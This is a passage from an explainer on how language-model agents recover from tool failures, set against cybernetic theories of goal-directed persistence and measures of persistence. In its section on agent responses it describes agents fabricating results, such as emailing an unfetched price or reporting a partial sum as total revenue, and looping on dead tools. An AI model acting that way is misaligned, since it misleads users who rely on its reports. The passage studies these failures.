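# Error recovery and persistence of language-model agents in feedback loops

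## What happens when an agent's action fails?

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with tools such as web services, databases and email. The model writes an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing its next action. Some of these actions fail in ordinary use. For example, a service may be down, a password may have expired, or a database may return only half its rows. Error recovery is whatever the agent then does to get back to its task.

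How agents recover from errors matters in practice because people now leave them to work unattended. It also matters in theory, because an agent that gets around an obstacle looks like it is pursuing a goal. Cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s, developed criteria for when a system is directed at a goal. These criteria depend largely on what the system does after something pushes it off course.

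### The loop and the transcript

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the current price of a share, convert it from dollars to euros, and email the figure to a colleague. The agent has a price tool, a currency converter and an email tool. The share price is $200 and a dollar buys €0.90, so the email should say €180. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with this structure, in which source tools fetch information, processor tools transform it, and action tools change something in the outside world. Each step uses the result of the one before, so if the price is wrong, the emailed figure will be wrong even though the converter works correctly.

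The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead. Codex resends the whole history each time, so the server doesn't need to store the conversation between requests. This growing history, called the transcript, is the run's only memory apart from anything the agent has saved in files.

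Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gives the step as an equation, which in plain notation reads:

C(t+1) = C(t) + (a(t), o(t))

Here C(t) is the transcript at step t, a(t) is the action the model wrote, o(t) is whatever the action returned, and the plus sign means "append". In the example, C(0) holds the instructions, the tool list and the request about the share. The model writes a call to the price tool, but the price service is down and returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable". C(1) is then C(0) with the call and the error added at the end, and the model chooses its next action based on that text.

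The failure reaches the model "only as text" inside the history it receives as input (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026, *Same Error, Different Recovery*). The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout the run. So when an agent "learns" from an error halfway through a task, the same model is responding to a longer input, with some randomness in how it picks its words.

A model may see only a condensed version of an earlier error, or may never see the error at all. Once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction, and an early error may survive only in condensed form. Other errors never reach the transcript. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a flight-booking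 tool that rejects dates in the past. If the client program intercepts the rejection, the model never receives the reason. Under those conditions, the coding tool Cursor typically sent the same bad request three times. If the model instead receives a message with today's date and the rule that flights must be in the future, it can correct the year. The protocol's maintainers accepted the proposal.

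### Failures, and changes that are not failures

Zhu and colleagues distinguish explicit tool failures, which return an error message, from silent ones (they call them "implicit"), which return a normal-looking result that is wrong or incomplete. Either kind can be transient, meaning a retry may work, or permanent, meaning it will not. The price tool can fail in all four ways.

| | Transient | Permanent |
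|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The service is briefly overloaded and returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" | The provider has retired the tool, which returns "410 Tool Permanently Removed" |
| Silent | The first call returns $120; a second call would return $200 | Every call returns $120 |

The wording of an explicit error often indicates whether waiting before a retry could help. "Too many requests" suggests waiting, while "access forbidden" suggests that waiting is useless. But Woo and colleagues class a missing file or a program that exits with an error code as ambiguous, because the right next step depends on the rest of the task.

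Some silent failures are much easier to detect than others. Some of those in ToolMaze contradict themselves or the laws of physics, and a share price of minus $200 would be obviously wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, created subtler ones by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list while keeping the format intact. If a tool reports a price of $120 for a $200 share, for example, an agent can detect the error only by comparing the price with something else, such as a second source or an earlier quotation. Incomplete data can be even harder to detect, since every item in it may be true. In an experiment by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. An agent added them up correctly but reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the full table came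 to $48,750.

A plan can also go wrong while every tool works. Say the agent reads the price at $200, the converter takes a while, and by the time the email is ready the share trades at $206. The transcript still contains $200, which was correct when the harness added it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, which it calls stale information. In its clinic-booking task, a portal shows a session's location, which changes without notice when the agent moves on to the booking form. The agent can still go back and check the original page. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the form gave no further information, and in 2 when it included a reminder and a link to the source. It booked correctly in 15 when the form displayed the new location, so it could evidently use the new value once it had it.

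An agent may need more than the updated value to recover from a failed action. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is buying the cheapest available flight when fares change partway through the task. The agent then has to compare the flights again, because a different one may now be cheapest.

### What an agent can do next

Seven responses cover most of what agents do after a failure or a change of this kind.

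| Response | In the price example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Calls the price tool again, unchanged | A transient failure, if repeating the call does no harm |
| Repair the call | Replaces "Apple" with the ticker "AAPL" after the tool rejects the name | A call with a correctable mistake in it |
| Replan | Fetches the exchange rate first and comes back to the price later | A step that can wait, or a situation that has changed |
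| Work around | Takes the price from a second provider | A permanent failure with another permitted route |
| Stop and report | Tells the user that no price is available and sends nothing | A permanent failure with no permitted route |
| Loop | Calls the dead price tool until the step limit runs out | Nowhere |
| Fabricate | Emails a price that no tool returned | Nowhere |

The categories overlap. A workaround usually involves some replanning, but an agent can also replan and keep using the original tool, for example by changing only the order of the steps. Every useful response requires the agent to notice that something is wrong. Kraishan therefore scores noticing a fault separately from changing course and from completing the task, because an agent that misses a fault needs a different fix from one that notices it but can't find a way around it.

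A useful retry and a loop both start with repeating a failed action, and they differ in whether the evidence still supports repeating it. In the testbed that Kaynar and colleagues built, a timeout has a one-half chance of clearing on each retry, while a permission error never clears. An agent that cannot tell from the message which kind of fault it faces might start by treating the two as equally likely. A transient fault would last through four retries only one time in sixteen, while a permanent fault always would, so after four failed retries the chance that the fault is transient is 1 in 17, about 6 percent. The first retry was reasonable, but a fifth probably isn't, and the agent should look for another provider instead.

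If there is no other provider, the agent should stop, and benchmarks now give credit for this. ToolMaze includes tasks with only one possible path. When a tool on that path fails permanently, the benchmark rewards the agent for ending the task and reporting the failure. STT-Arena includes impossible tasks, which the agent passes only if it recognises that no solution exists and tells the user. If only completed tasks counted, an agent that correctly stopped would score no better than one that gave up after a single 503 error. Stopping can also be right when another route exists, if the agent has been refused permission, because the user may never have meant to allow that route.

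Retrying can go wrong at the last step of the example. Suppose the price and the conversion are fine, but the email tool times out. The request may never have arrived, it may still be in transit, or the server may have sent the email and the confirmation got lost on the way back. Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a timeout looks identical in all three cases. Retrying without checking which one occurred is right in the first case, but gives the colleague two emails in the others.

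Checking the Sent folder before trying again doesn't reliably prevent duplicates. In Li's simulated mail service, a search of that folder lags two minutes behind, and some timed-out requests go through 90 seconds late, so an agent that checks at once finds nothing, sends again, and produces a duplicate. Li proves that the problem is general. Any policy that relies only on what the agent can observe, and that always completes the task within some fixed time when the original request was lost, must at some point send again. If the original is instead delayed past that point, the agent observes the same things and sends again, so both requests go through. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. The better solution is to build protection into the tool by having the agent attach a unique label, known as an idempotency key, to the request and having the service execute at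 most one request with each key. The price lookup doesn't need this protection, because reading a price twice changes nothing.

Fabrication needs a careful definition because the term can cover different errors. Kaynar and colleagues grade each run as correct, an honest failure or fabricated, and they count as fabricated any wrong or unsupported value that the agent asserts as fact, including the $32,000 total. That agent added up real figures returned by a tool but wrongly presented the sum as the total for the whole table. An agent that emails a price of €171 without having obtained any price makes a different error, even if the recipient is equally misled. A program that compares answers with the data the tools returned would catch the invented price but miss the error in the $32,000 total, because that total matches the rows the agent received.

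### The thermostat comparison

A thermostat handles disturbances with a much simpler mechanism. If it is set to 20°C in a room at 17°C, the three-degree gap turns the heating on. As the room warms, the gap closes and the heating stops. If someone opens a window, the temperature falls, the gap reopens and the heating comes back on. The thermostat does this without any information about the window.

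This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal produces changes that reduce the gap. "Negative" refers to the direction of the effect, so bad news is not necessarily negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics, described behaviour controlled by "the margin of error at which the object stands at a given time" relative to a goal. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, u = K(r − y), where r is the target, y the measured value, K the strength of the response and u the correction. With K at half a kilowatt per degree, a heater aiming at 20°C supplies 1.5 kilowatts at 17°C and 0.5 at 19°C. A heater on a timer has no such loop and runs the same whether the window is open or shut. A correction that is too strong or too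 late can overshoot the target, so *Physical AI* (2026) warns against equating negative feedback with stability.

Wang and colleagues apply the scheme to agents. The transcript becomes the state of the system, the model becomes the regulator, and the tool result becomes the feedback signal. They also note an important difference, which is that the feedback is text rather than a measured quantity. The thermostat subtracts 17 from 20 to get the size and direction of the gap. "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" contains neither, because it describes one call and not how far the agent is from getting a correct email into the colleague's inbox. The model has to work out what is still missing by comparing the error message with the user's request, which is also in the transcript. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which applies control theory to models that revise their own answers, has the same problem.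 Its target is only implicit, and a separate detector has to estimate the error without a correct answer to compare against.

Both a thermostat and a language-model agent can fail without detecting it. A thermostat set to 20°C whose thermometer reads two degrees too high will settle at 18°C and never correct itself. The more important difference is whether their response to an error is sure to reduce it. A thermostat is wired to turn on the heat when it detects cold, but recording a failed call in an agent's transcript doesn't guarantee that the model will be less likely to repeat it. In the six small models that Gumaan tested, the record made repetition more likely. It is therefore unclear whether a result in a transcript is an error signal like the thermostat's, or only text from which a model may or may not derive one.

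## What does cybernetics require of a system that persists toward a goal?

Whether a tool result counts as an error signal depends on what an error signal must do. From the 1940s onwards, cyberneticists and philosophers of biology tried to explain what a thermostat, a homing torpedo and a hunting falcon have in common without mentioning minds or intentions. Their requirements grew over time. The first accounts required a signal from the goal, later ones required success in varied circumstances and a certain arrangement of parts, and a recent one also requires a sensible way of giving up.

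### Steering by the error

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A clock fails this test because its hands move toward no final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A gun fails too, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target passes, and they called such machines intrinsically purposeful.

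Suppose the torpedo homes on the noise of a ship's propellers. When the noise is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the noise is equal on both sides. The signal comes from the goal and keeps arriving while the torpedo moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast this kind of behaviour with a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably over before nerve impulses could get from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so if the frog jumps, the snake misses.

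"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, even though the snake gets no signal from the frog once the strike begins. This is consistent with its statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback only if one look at the frog before the strike provides enough of a signal. One look isn't enough for persistence, because a system that looks once and then acts can't return to its course after something pushes it off.

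Feedback can also include prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba follows the source that attracts it. Both count as feedback behaviour in the 1943 scheme, so a system can steer by its errors without predicting what its target will do.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to the 1943 paper's definitions. The paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a static object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The paper also leaves "correlation" undefined. If the word means only that two things are related to each other in some way, as Taylor assumed, it is hard to see what the definition excludes, since even a stone that rolls to the foot of a hill ends up in a definite spatial relation to the hill.

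In defending their view in 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted much of this breadth. In *Teleology*, a philosophical survey of goals and functions, Tugby (2024) reports that they held that purposefulness comes in degrees and gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as simple examples. They also declined to infer a machine's goal from its designer's intentions. A weapon, for example, might pursue people whom its designer never meant to harm.

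### The same end by different routes

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), focused on results rather than on the mechanism of feedback. They considered how wide a range of circumstances a system can cope with and still reach the same end. They helped develop two terms that philosophers still use, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have stopped it from reaching the outcome.

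Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates plasticity and persistence with a falcon. The falcon shows plasticity by making its way to any nearby prey from wherever it starts in a grassy field. It shows persistence by adjusting its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way. For Braithwaite, different starting points include different surroundings as well as different positions in the same field.

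Sommerhoff's definitions also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. The claim is that the falcon would have flown differently in a crosswind and still reached the prey, and one successful hunt on a still day does little to prove this. Conant and Ashby (1970) thought Sommerhoff's treatment, which specifies five variables, was perhaps the most general approach to regulation.

An experimenter can test these ideas without first examining the system's internals. They can guess at a goal, put the system in different situations, and check whether its behaviour changes in the ways that reaching the goal would require.

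The range of circumstances in which a thermostat can reach its goal depends partly on the power of its heater. Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Holding it at 20°C when the outside temperature is 0°C takes 2 kilowatts. A thermostat with a 2-kilowatt heater therefore works down to 0°C outside, while one with the same thermometer and setting but a 3-kilowatt heater works down to −10°C. At −5°C the weaker heater runs constantly and the room stays below 20°C, so an observer could not tell it from a heater whose switch has stuck on.

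### Parts that compensate for each other

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), described what has to happen among a system's parts. As Tugby reconstructs the analysis, a system S has parts A, B and C, and its state at any moment is

(Ax, By, Cz)

where x, y and z stand for the condition that each part is in. G is the goal state. Suppose S is in G, and one part changes in a way that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. S is "directively organised" toward G if its parts then change so that S stays in G, or at least heads back to it.

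*Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau, 1992) sets out a standard example, the regulation of water in a mammal's blood, which is about 90 percent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks and the share of water rises, the kidneys and muscles adjust their rates to lower it. If the animal sweats, they adjust in the other direction. The animal can survive only a certain range of drinking and sweating, and Nagel used the width of this range to measure how directively organised a system is. By that measure, the thermostat with the 3-kilowatt heater is more directively organised than the one with the 2-kilowatt heater.

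In lectures in 1977, Nagel stressed a further condition, which has roots in Sommerhoff's work. The variables that govern the behaviour must be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. If someone unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any angle. No law of nature connects the two, so the connection comes from how the machine is built.

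Nagel also denied that following a program is enough to make behavior goal-directed. Suppes (2012) reports his counterexample, the knee-jerk reflex, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. A built-in program controls the kick, but the reflex doesn't persist, so it isn't goal-directed.

### A second loop for when correction fails

All of these accounts assume that the system's corrections push in the right direction. In *Design for a Brain*, W. Ross Ashby (1952) gives an example where they don't. An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the flaps on the wings that control roll. If a mechanic connects them the wrong way round, the autopilot still responds to each error, but every response makes the roll worse until the aeroplane crashes. Ashby observes that the autopilot "would persist in its wrong action to the very end".

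Ashby's remedy was a second loop that changes how the first one responds. He called a system with both loops ultrastable. In his later definition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces, the first loop runs all the time between the environment and the part that reacts to it. The second is much slower and acts only when certain variables go outside set limits. It then resets the reacting part so that it responds differently to the environment.

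Di Paolo (2006) matches the two loops to two kinds of disturbance that organisms meet: frequent small pushes and occasional lasting changes in their conditions. For an aeroplane, a gust of wind is a small push and the crossed ailerons are a lasting change.

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to check the reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent a current to the other three, so a movement of one magnet affected all of them. A rotary switch on each unit controlled how incoming current acted on its magnet. Each switch had 25 positions, with values Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches had 390,625 possible combinations. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved that unit's switch to its next position.

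In one run with a single unit connected to itself, the magnet returned to the centre when Ashby pushed it. He then reversed a connection, the equivalent of crossing the ailerons. The magnet swung away from the centre, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another test he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat found a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, but the homeostat became unstable again when he removed it.

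The second loop needs no insight into what went wrong. Ashby spelled out trial and error in five rules:

1. The organism makes trials only when something irritates it.
2. Each trial lasts for a limited time.
3. Trials continue as long as the irritation does.
4. A new trial need not be better than the last one, only different.
5. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation.

He found the pattern in the biologist Herbert Jennings's account of how *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, responds to a stream of irritating carmine grains. It usually bends aside first, then briefly reverses the current that carries the grains toward it, then contracts into its tube. If the grains are still there when it comes out, it contracts again at once and skips the earlier responses. Eventually it breaks loose and swims away.

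The limits that trigger the second loop also determine the system's goal. Ashby gives the example of an ultrastable unit that changes its setting whenever its input leaves the range from 0 to 10. If the input is 5a − 20, where a is some quantity in the environment, the unit will settle only when a is between 4 and 6. Changing only the sensor, so that the input is 5a + 5, gives the unit a new goal of keeping a between −1 and 1.

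### Ending an action

Ashby's fifth rule ends the process only when a trial succeeds. Jennings had noted that an organism will eventually reach a condition that relieves it "provided such a condition exists". If none exists, Ashby's rules never end the process.

*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama, 2025) defines an action as goal-directed only if the goal shapes it from start to finish. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking toward it, but bending down to pick it up is directed at the note. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. To meet the definition, the action must then end in success, continued effort that takes account of the failure, or coherent abandonment.

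Both success and failure have to affect what the system does next. A person who keeps searching for a glass after finding it is doing something other than looking for a glass. For failure, Barandiaran and Rama distinguish three similar-looking kinds of repetition. Knocking several times on a door serves the goal, because it is a reasonable way to get someone's attention. A faulty washing machine that runs the same program over and over is insensitive to the result. In the third case, the action stays the same but the goal changes, as when someone whose bank card fails may swipe it again to test whether the card or the reader is broken.

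Abandonment makes sense in their account because goals sit inside larger goals. Their example is a person at a party who wants ginger ale, finds none in the fridge or pantry, and tries a shop and then a café. If every source had failed, the person would have had to give up on ginger ale but could still have had another drink. Giving up one goal is coherent when the next action fits the larger goal that the first one served. If a system merely halts, an observer sees no next action that fits a larger goal, even if the system records the attempt as a failure.

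They also refuse to equate a goal with whatever state a system settles into. Under that definition, no system could fail, because whatever state it ended in would count as its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die.

They use "persistence" for continuing after a failure, even by blind repetition, and "compensation" for what Nagel called persistence. They also tie goals to the way an organism's habits sustain one another, so in their view a robot that halts when its task is done may only have followed a sequence of instructions. An outside observer can check how a machine responds to success and failure, but it is much less clear how to check whether its habits sustain one another, or whether a machine's habits could.

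### Does a ball in a bowl have a goal?

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every push, whatever the direction. It is therefore plastic and persistent in the plain sense of those words, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. We can't exclude it by its mathematics, because the force on the ball has the same form as the thermostat's correction. Near the bottom, that force is roughly −kx, where x is the ball's distance from the bottom and k depends on the ball's weight and the curve of the bowl. The thermostat's correction, u = K(r − y), becomes −Ky when the target r is zero.

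One reply is to accept the ball as a very weak case of goal-directedness. Tugby points out that Braithwaite and Nagel already allowed for degrees, and the ball copes with only a narrow range of disturbances. For example, it doesn't return to the bowl after someone takes it out. Lee and McShea (2020) have since proposed numerical measures of these degrees. Nagel resisted this reply because if nearly every process that returns to equilibrium is goal-directed, the term no longer distinguishes anything.

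Nagel preferred to exclude the ball with the independence condition. The laws of motion fix both the force that displaces the ball and the force that returns it, whereas only the linkage connects the governor's arms to the speed of the engine. Bedau tested this idea and its relatives against a series of increasingly strange pendulums:

| Proposed condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature |
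| At least two independent forces restore it | A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it |
| The restoring forces work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles respond separately to the blood, so the condition wrongly excludes them |
| The disturbing and restoring forces are independent | A goal-directed system in good order balances the two, so the condition wrongly excludes it |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | A ball in a bowl, which loses its balance of forces when someone shatters the bowl |
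| The causal link between them is complex and indirect | A pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The fifth row contains a reply to Nagel's point about the governor. Unhitching the governor shows that the balance depends on how the engine is built, but breaking the bowl shows the same about the ball. This reply seems right, and it makes it doubtful that the independence condition excludes the ball.

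However, none of the six conditions requires a part that measures the gap. A thermostat has a thermometer whose reading switches the heater, while a ball in a bowl is guided only by the bowl's slope. Tugby notes that requiring a negative feedback mechanism, with something like a sensor, also excludes balls and pendulums. Bedau's examples are therefore a stronger objection to Nagel's condition than to the older idea from 1943. But a feedback mechanism of the 1943 kind needs a signal from its goal, and some goals can't produce one.

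### Goals that a system never reaches

Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in 1950, and Israel Scheffler gave it its best-known form in 1963. A dog in a closed cave paws at the door, but the door never opens. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, with no mouse to send it a signal. Both animals seem to have a goal they never reach. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so its crouching doesn't show whether it is waiting for a mouse or for cream.

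Douglas Ehring (1984) added the example of a bird of prey that systematically misses, usually wounding its prey and rarely killing it. If we inferred its goal from its record, we would conclude that it aims to wound. Other goals can never be reached. Scientists may spend years looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist, and we could never identify that goal from their successes because there would be none.

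It is hard to define a system's goal by what the system would do in other circumstances. On such a definition, a dog behind a shut door has the goal of getting out if it would leave were the door opened. But suppose it is freezing outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and stays in, although it had been trying to get out. Adding "provided that the dog's goal doesn't change" makes the definition circular. Andrew Woodfield suggested, on Braithwaite's behalf, ruling out obstacles instead. But if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes that the dog would leave unless something stopped it, which is true of everything.

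Tugby concludes that facts about what a system would do are evidence of its goal but don't make it the goal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define goals in terms of what a system would do, but it matters less to an experimenter, who needs evidence more than a definition. If a dog scratches at a door, for example, opening the door on several mild days and several freezing ones would show whether the dog wants to leave or just likes scratching at wood.

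Another reply came from Frederick Adams, who argued in 1979 that a feedback system compares its state with an internal representation of its target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. On this account, the undersized heater at −5°C has the goal of 20°C because its dial is set to 20°C, while a heater with a stuck switch does not have that goal. Critics doubt that a dial represents anything to the thermostat, and Ehring argued that the proposal is circular. Whether or not the dial is a representation, it is a useful record of the setting against which the machine corrects itself.

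Barandiaran and Rama treat impossible goals differently, because in their account a goal can guide behaviour without being achievable. A migrating bird still flies toward a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and its flight is goal-directed because of how it steers and what it does when it fails. A system's behaviour on an impossible task can therefore still show that it has a goal.

### Does the goal have to be good for something?

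Bedau drew a more radical conclusion from the pendulums, arguing that no amount of added complexity makes a pendulum goal-directed, because it would still lack value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble rolling in a bowl need not benefit anyone.

Bedau supports this by adding a beneficiary, an animal whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The marble moves exactly as it would on a kitchen table, but now its motion contributes to a goal, the animal's balance. For Bedau, something is good for a creature if it promotes interests that the creature has whether or not anyone else cares about them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but it has no interests, so the water isn't good for it.

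The argument explains why people hesitate over the marble, but it has a serious drawback. Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a weapon that pursues people whom its designer never meant to harm. It may benefit nobody, yet it tracks its victims as accurately as any working missile. If goals require a benefit, two weapons with identical mechanisms could differ in whether they have a goal, depending on who gains from the killing. Bedau could accept this result, because he holds that a system's causal workings don't settle whether it has a goal, but the distinction does little to help predict what the weapon will do next.

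### Six working criteria

The accounts yield six criteria that can be checked by testing or inspecting a machine. Bedau's requirement isn't among them, because neither testing nor inspection shows whether a goal is worth having. No author requires all six. Rosenblueth and colleagues require little beyond the error signal and the correction, Ashby's rules of trial and error include no rule for giving up, and Barandiaran and Rama don't require Nagel's independent variables.

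| Criterion | What it requires | Main source | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error signal | Information about the gap between the present state and the goal reaches the system while it acts | Rosenblueth and colleagues | The torpedo picks up more propeller noise on its left than on its right |
| Correction | After a disturbance, the system changes its behaviour in a way that brings it back toward the goal | Nagel (1961), building on Rosenblueth and colleagues | A current pushes the torpedo off course and the rudder turns it back |
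| Alternative routes | The system reaches the same goal from different starting points or by different paths | Sommerhoff and Braithwaite | The torpedo reaches the ship from either side, and goes around a sandbank if one lies in the way |
| Change of strategy | When correction keeps failing, the system changes how it responds to the error | Ashby | Someone has crossed the rudder cables, and after the torpedo has veered too far from the noise, a second circuit reverses the steering |
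| Internal organisation | Separate parts, which could vary independently, work together because of how the system is built | Nagel (1977), building on Sommerhoff | With the wire between them cut, a thermostat's thermometer can show any temperature whether the heater is on or off |
| Proper stopping | The system stops when it succeeds, and when it fails it either continues in a way that could still work or gives up coherently | Barandiaran and Rama | A thermostat turns the heater off at 20°C, and if the heater is dead it stops trying and sounds an alarm |

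An ordinary thermostat meets only some of these requirements. It has an error signal, it corrects, and its parts are separate. It can start from many different temperatures, but the heater is its only means of warming the room. It can't change how it responds if someone wires the heater backwards, and if the heater breaks, the thermostat will keep trying to switch it on for as long as the room is cold.

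## How can persistence be told apart from chance and from ability?

When an agent's price tool fails, the agent may call a second provider because it read the error message or because it happened to pick that tool next. If it never gets a price, it may have given up too easily or been unable to write a valid call to the second provider. One run rarely shows which explanation is right. Biologists have a method to correct for chance, and researchers who test language models have one to correct for ability.

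### Correcting for chance

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat persistence as a bias. A persistent system moves toward its goal more often than a randomly moving one would from the same place. If G of its N moves bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance, its persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

A system that always approaches its goal has P = 1, and one that does no better than chance has P = 0. P depends only on how the system moves after a disturbance, whatever the disturbance was.

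R depends on the surroundings. On an open line, half of all random moves approach the goal, so R is 0.5. At the edge of a grid there may be three moves, only one of which leads closer, so R is 1/3. In a corner where both moves lead toward the goal, R is 1 and P is undefined, since even a random walker would go the right way.

In the mathematics of random walks, "persistence" instead means continuing in the same direction. A bacterium that swims in a straight line away from its food is very persistent in that sense, but not at all in Lee and McShea's.

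Their second measure, plasticity, compares journeys that start at different distances from the goal. It is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the line relating path length to starting distance. If a system heads straight for its goal, each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre of path, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra centimetre adds two, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea tried both measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where a chemical that attracts them was more concentrated toward one end. The bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble into a random new direction, and they swim for longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. In one stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 half-second moves, or 52 percent, went toward the higher concentration. With R = 0.5, this gives a P of about 0.04, and most of the channel gave similar values.

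Such a small bias is still unlikely to be luck. Chance would produce about 13,780 moves toward the attractant, and the bacteria made 549 more than that. The standard deviation would be 83 if the moves were independent, but moves within one straight swim are not, so the real margin of error is wider. Plasticity was 0.71 for one choice of finishing line and 0.50 for another.

In the second demonstration, a person moved one finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. Over 40 runs, the person first felt the heat about four grid units away on average. Between three and four units from the source, 85 of 120 moves went toward it. R at that distance was 0.44, so P was 0.48. Between eight and nine units away, P was only 0.09. Plasticity was 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added almost six steps.

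So the person was more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. Lee and McShea take this as a sign that the two properties are partly independent, though they warn against comparing the species because the two setups had little in common. They don't propose a value of P above which a system counts as goal-directed.

The person's moves beat chance even where the plate felt cold, partly because they kept away from the edges and favoured places they hadn't tried. A positive P therefore doesn't prove that a signal from the goal guided the moves. For example, an agent with five tools, only one of which works, needs five calls on average to find it if it picks at random each time, but only three if it tries them in order, which it can do without reading any error messages.

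### Counting an agent's calls

Suppose the price provider has retired its tool for good. The agent now has six steps left: find a second provider, look up the share's code there, fetch the price, fetch the exchange rate, convert, and send the email. At each point it can choose among five calls, and only one of them completes the next step, so R = 0.2. The agent finishes after ten calls, six of them useful. Its persistence is

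P = (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5

An agent choosing at random would finish within ten calls only about 0.6 percent of the time.

If the agent calls the dead tool ten times, none of the calls is useful, and P = (0 − 0.2)/0.8 = −0.25, the lowest possible score for this value of R. Lee and McShea read negative values as chance, because a system attracted to a goal would not be expected to do worse than random. Their measure therefore does not count such a loop as persistence.

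The score alone can't show that an agent is looping, because an agent choosing at random would also make no useful call in ten about 11 percent of the time. The transcript can distinguish the two, since a random agent would pick the dead tool ten times in a row only once in about ten million runs. A looping agent is persistent only in the random-walk sense of tending to repeat its last step.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents with a stated budget of eight actions typically answered on the eighth, while agents with a budget of sixteen typically answered on the sixteenth. With the larger budget, agents made roughly twice as many calls to a source that kept failing but succeeded no more often. Measuring persistence by counting calls would therefore make them look twice as persistent.

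Using P on real agents requires a way to measure their distance to the goal. The invented example has one only because it lists six steps. Real tasks often have several routes, and a good workaround may look like a detour at first. Tasks with a numerical target avoid much of this difficulty. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to collect a set number of valid items from a code repository, and a separate program checks each one. If the target is 50 and the program has accepted 30, the distance is 20, and submitting a duplicate doesn't change it.

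Even with a good measure of distance to the goal, sensible behaviour can lower P. The four wasted calls in the example could have been retries, made while the agent still had reason to think the fault would clear. That agent would have made no mistakes but would still score 0.5. A tool call can give the agent information without changing its distance from the goal, whereas the bacteria and the finger always moved either toward the goal or away from it.

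R is harder to defend than the distance. The example assumes five equally likely calls, but a language model writes its calls as free text, and almost no random string of text is a valid call. The same run, with six useful calls in ten, gets a very different score depending on what "random" means:

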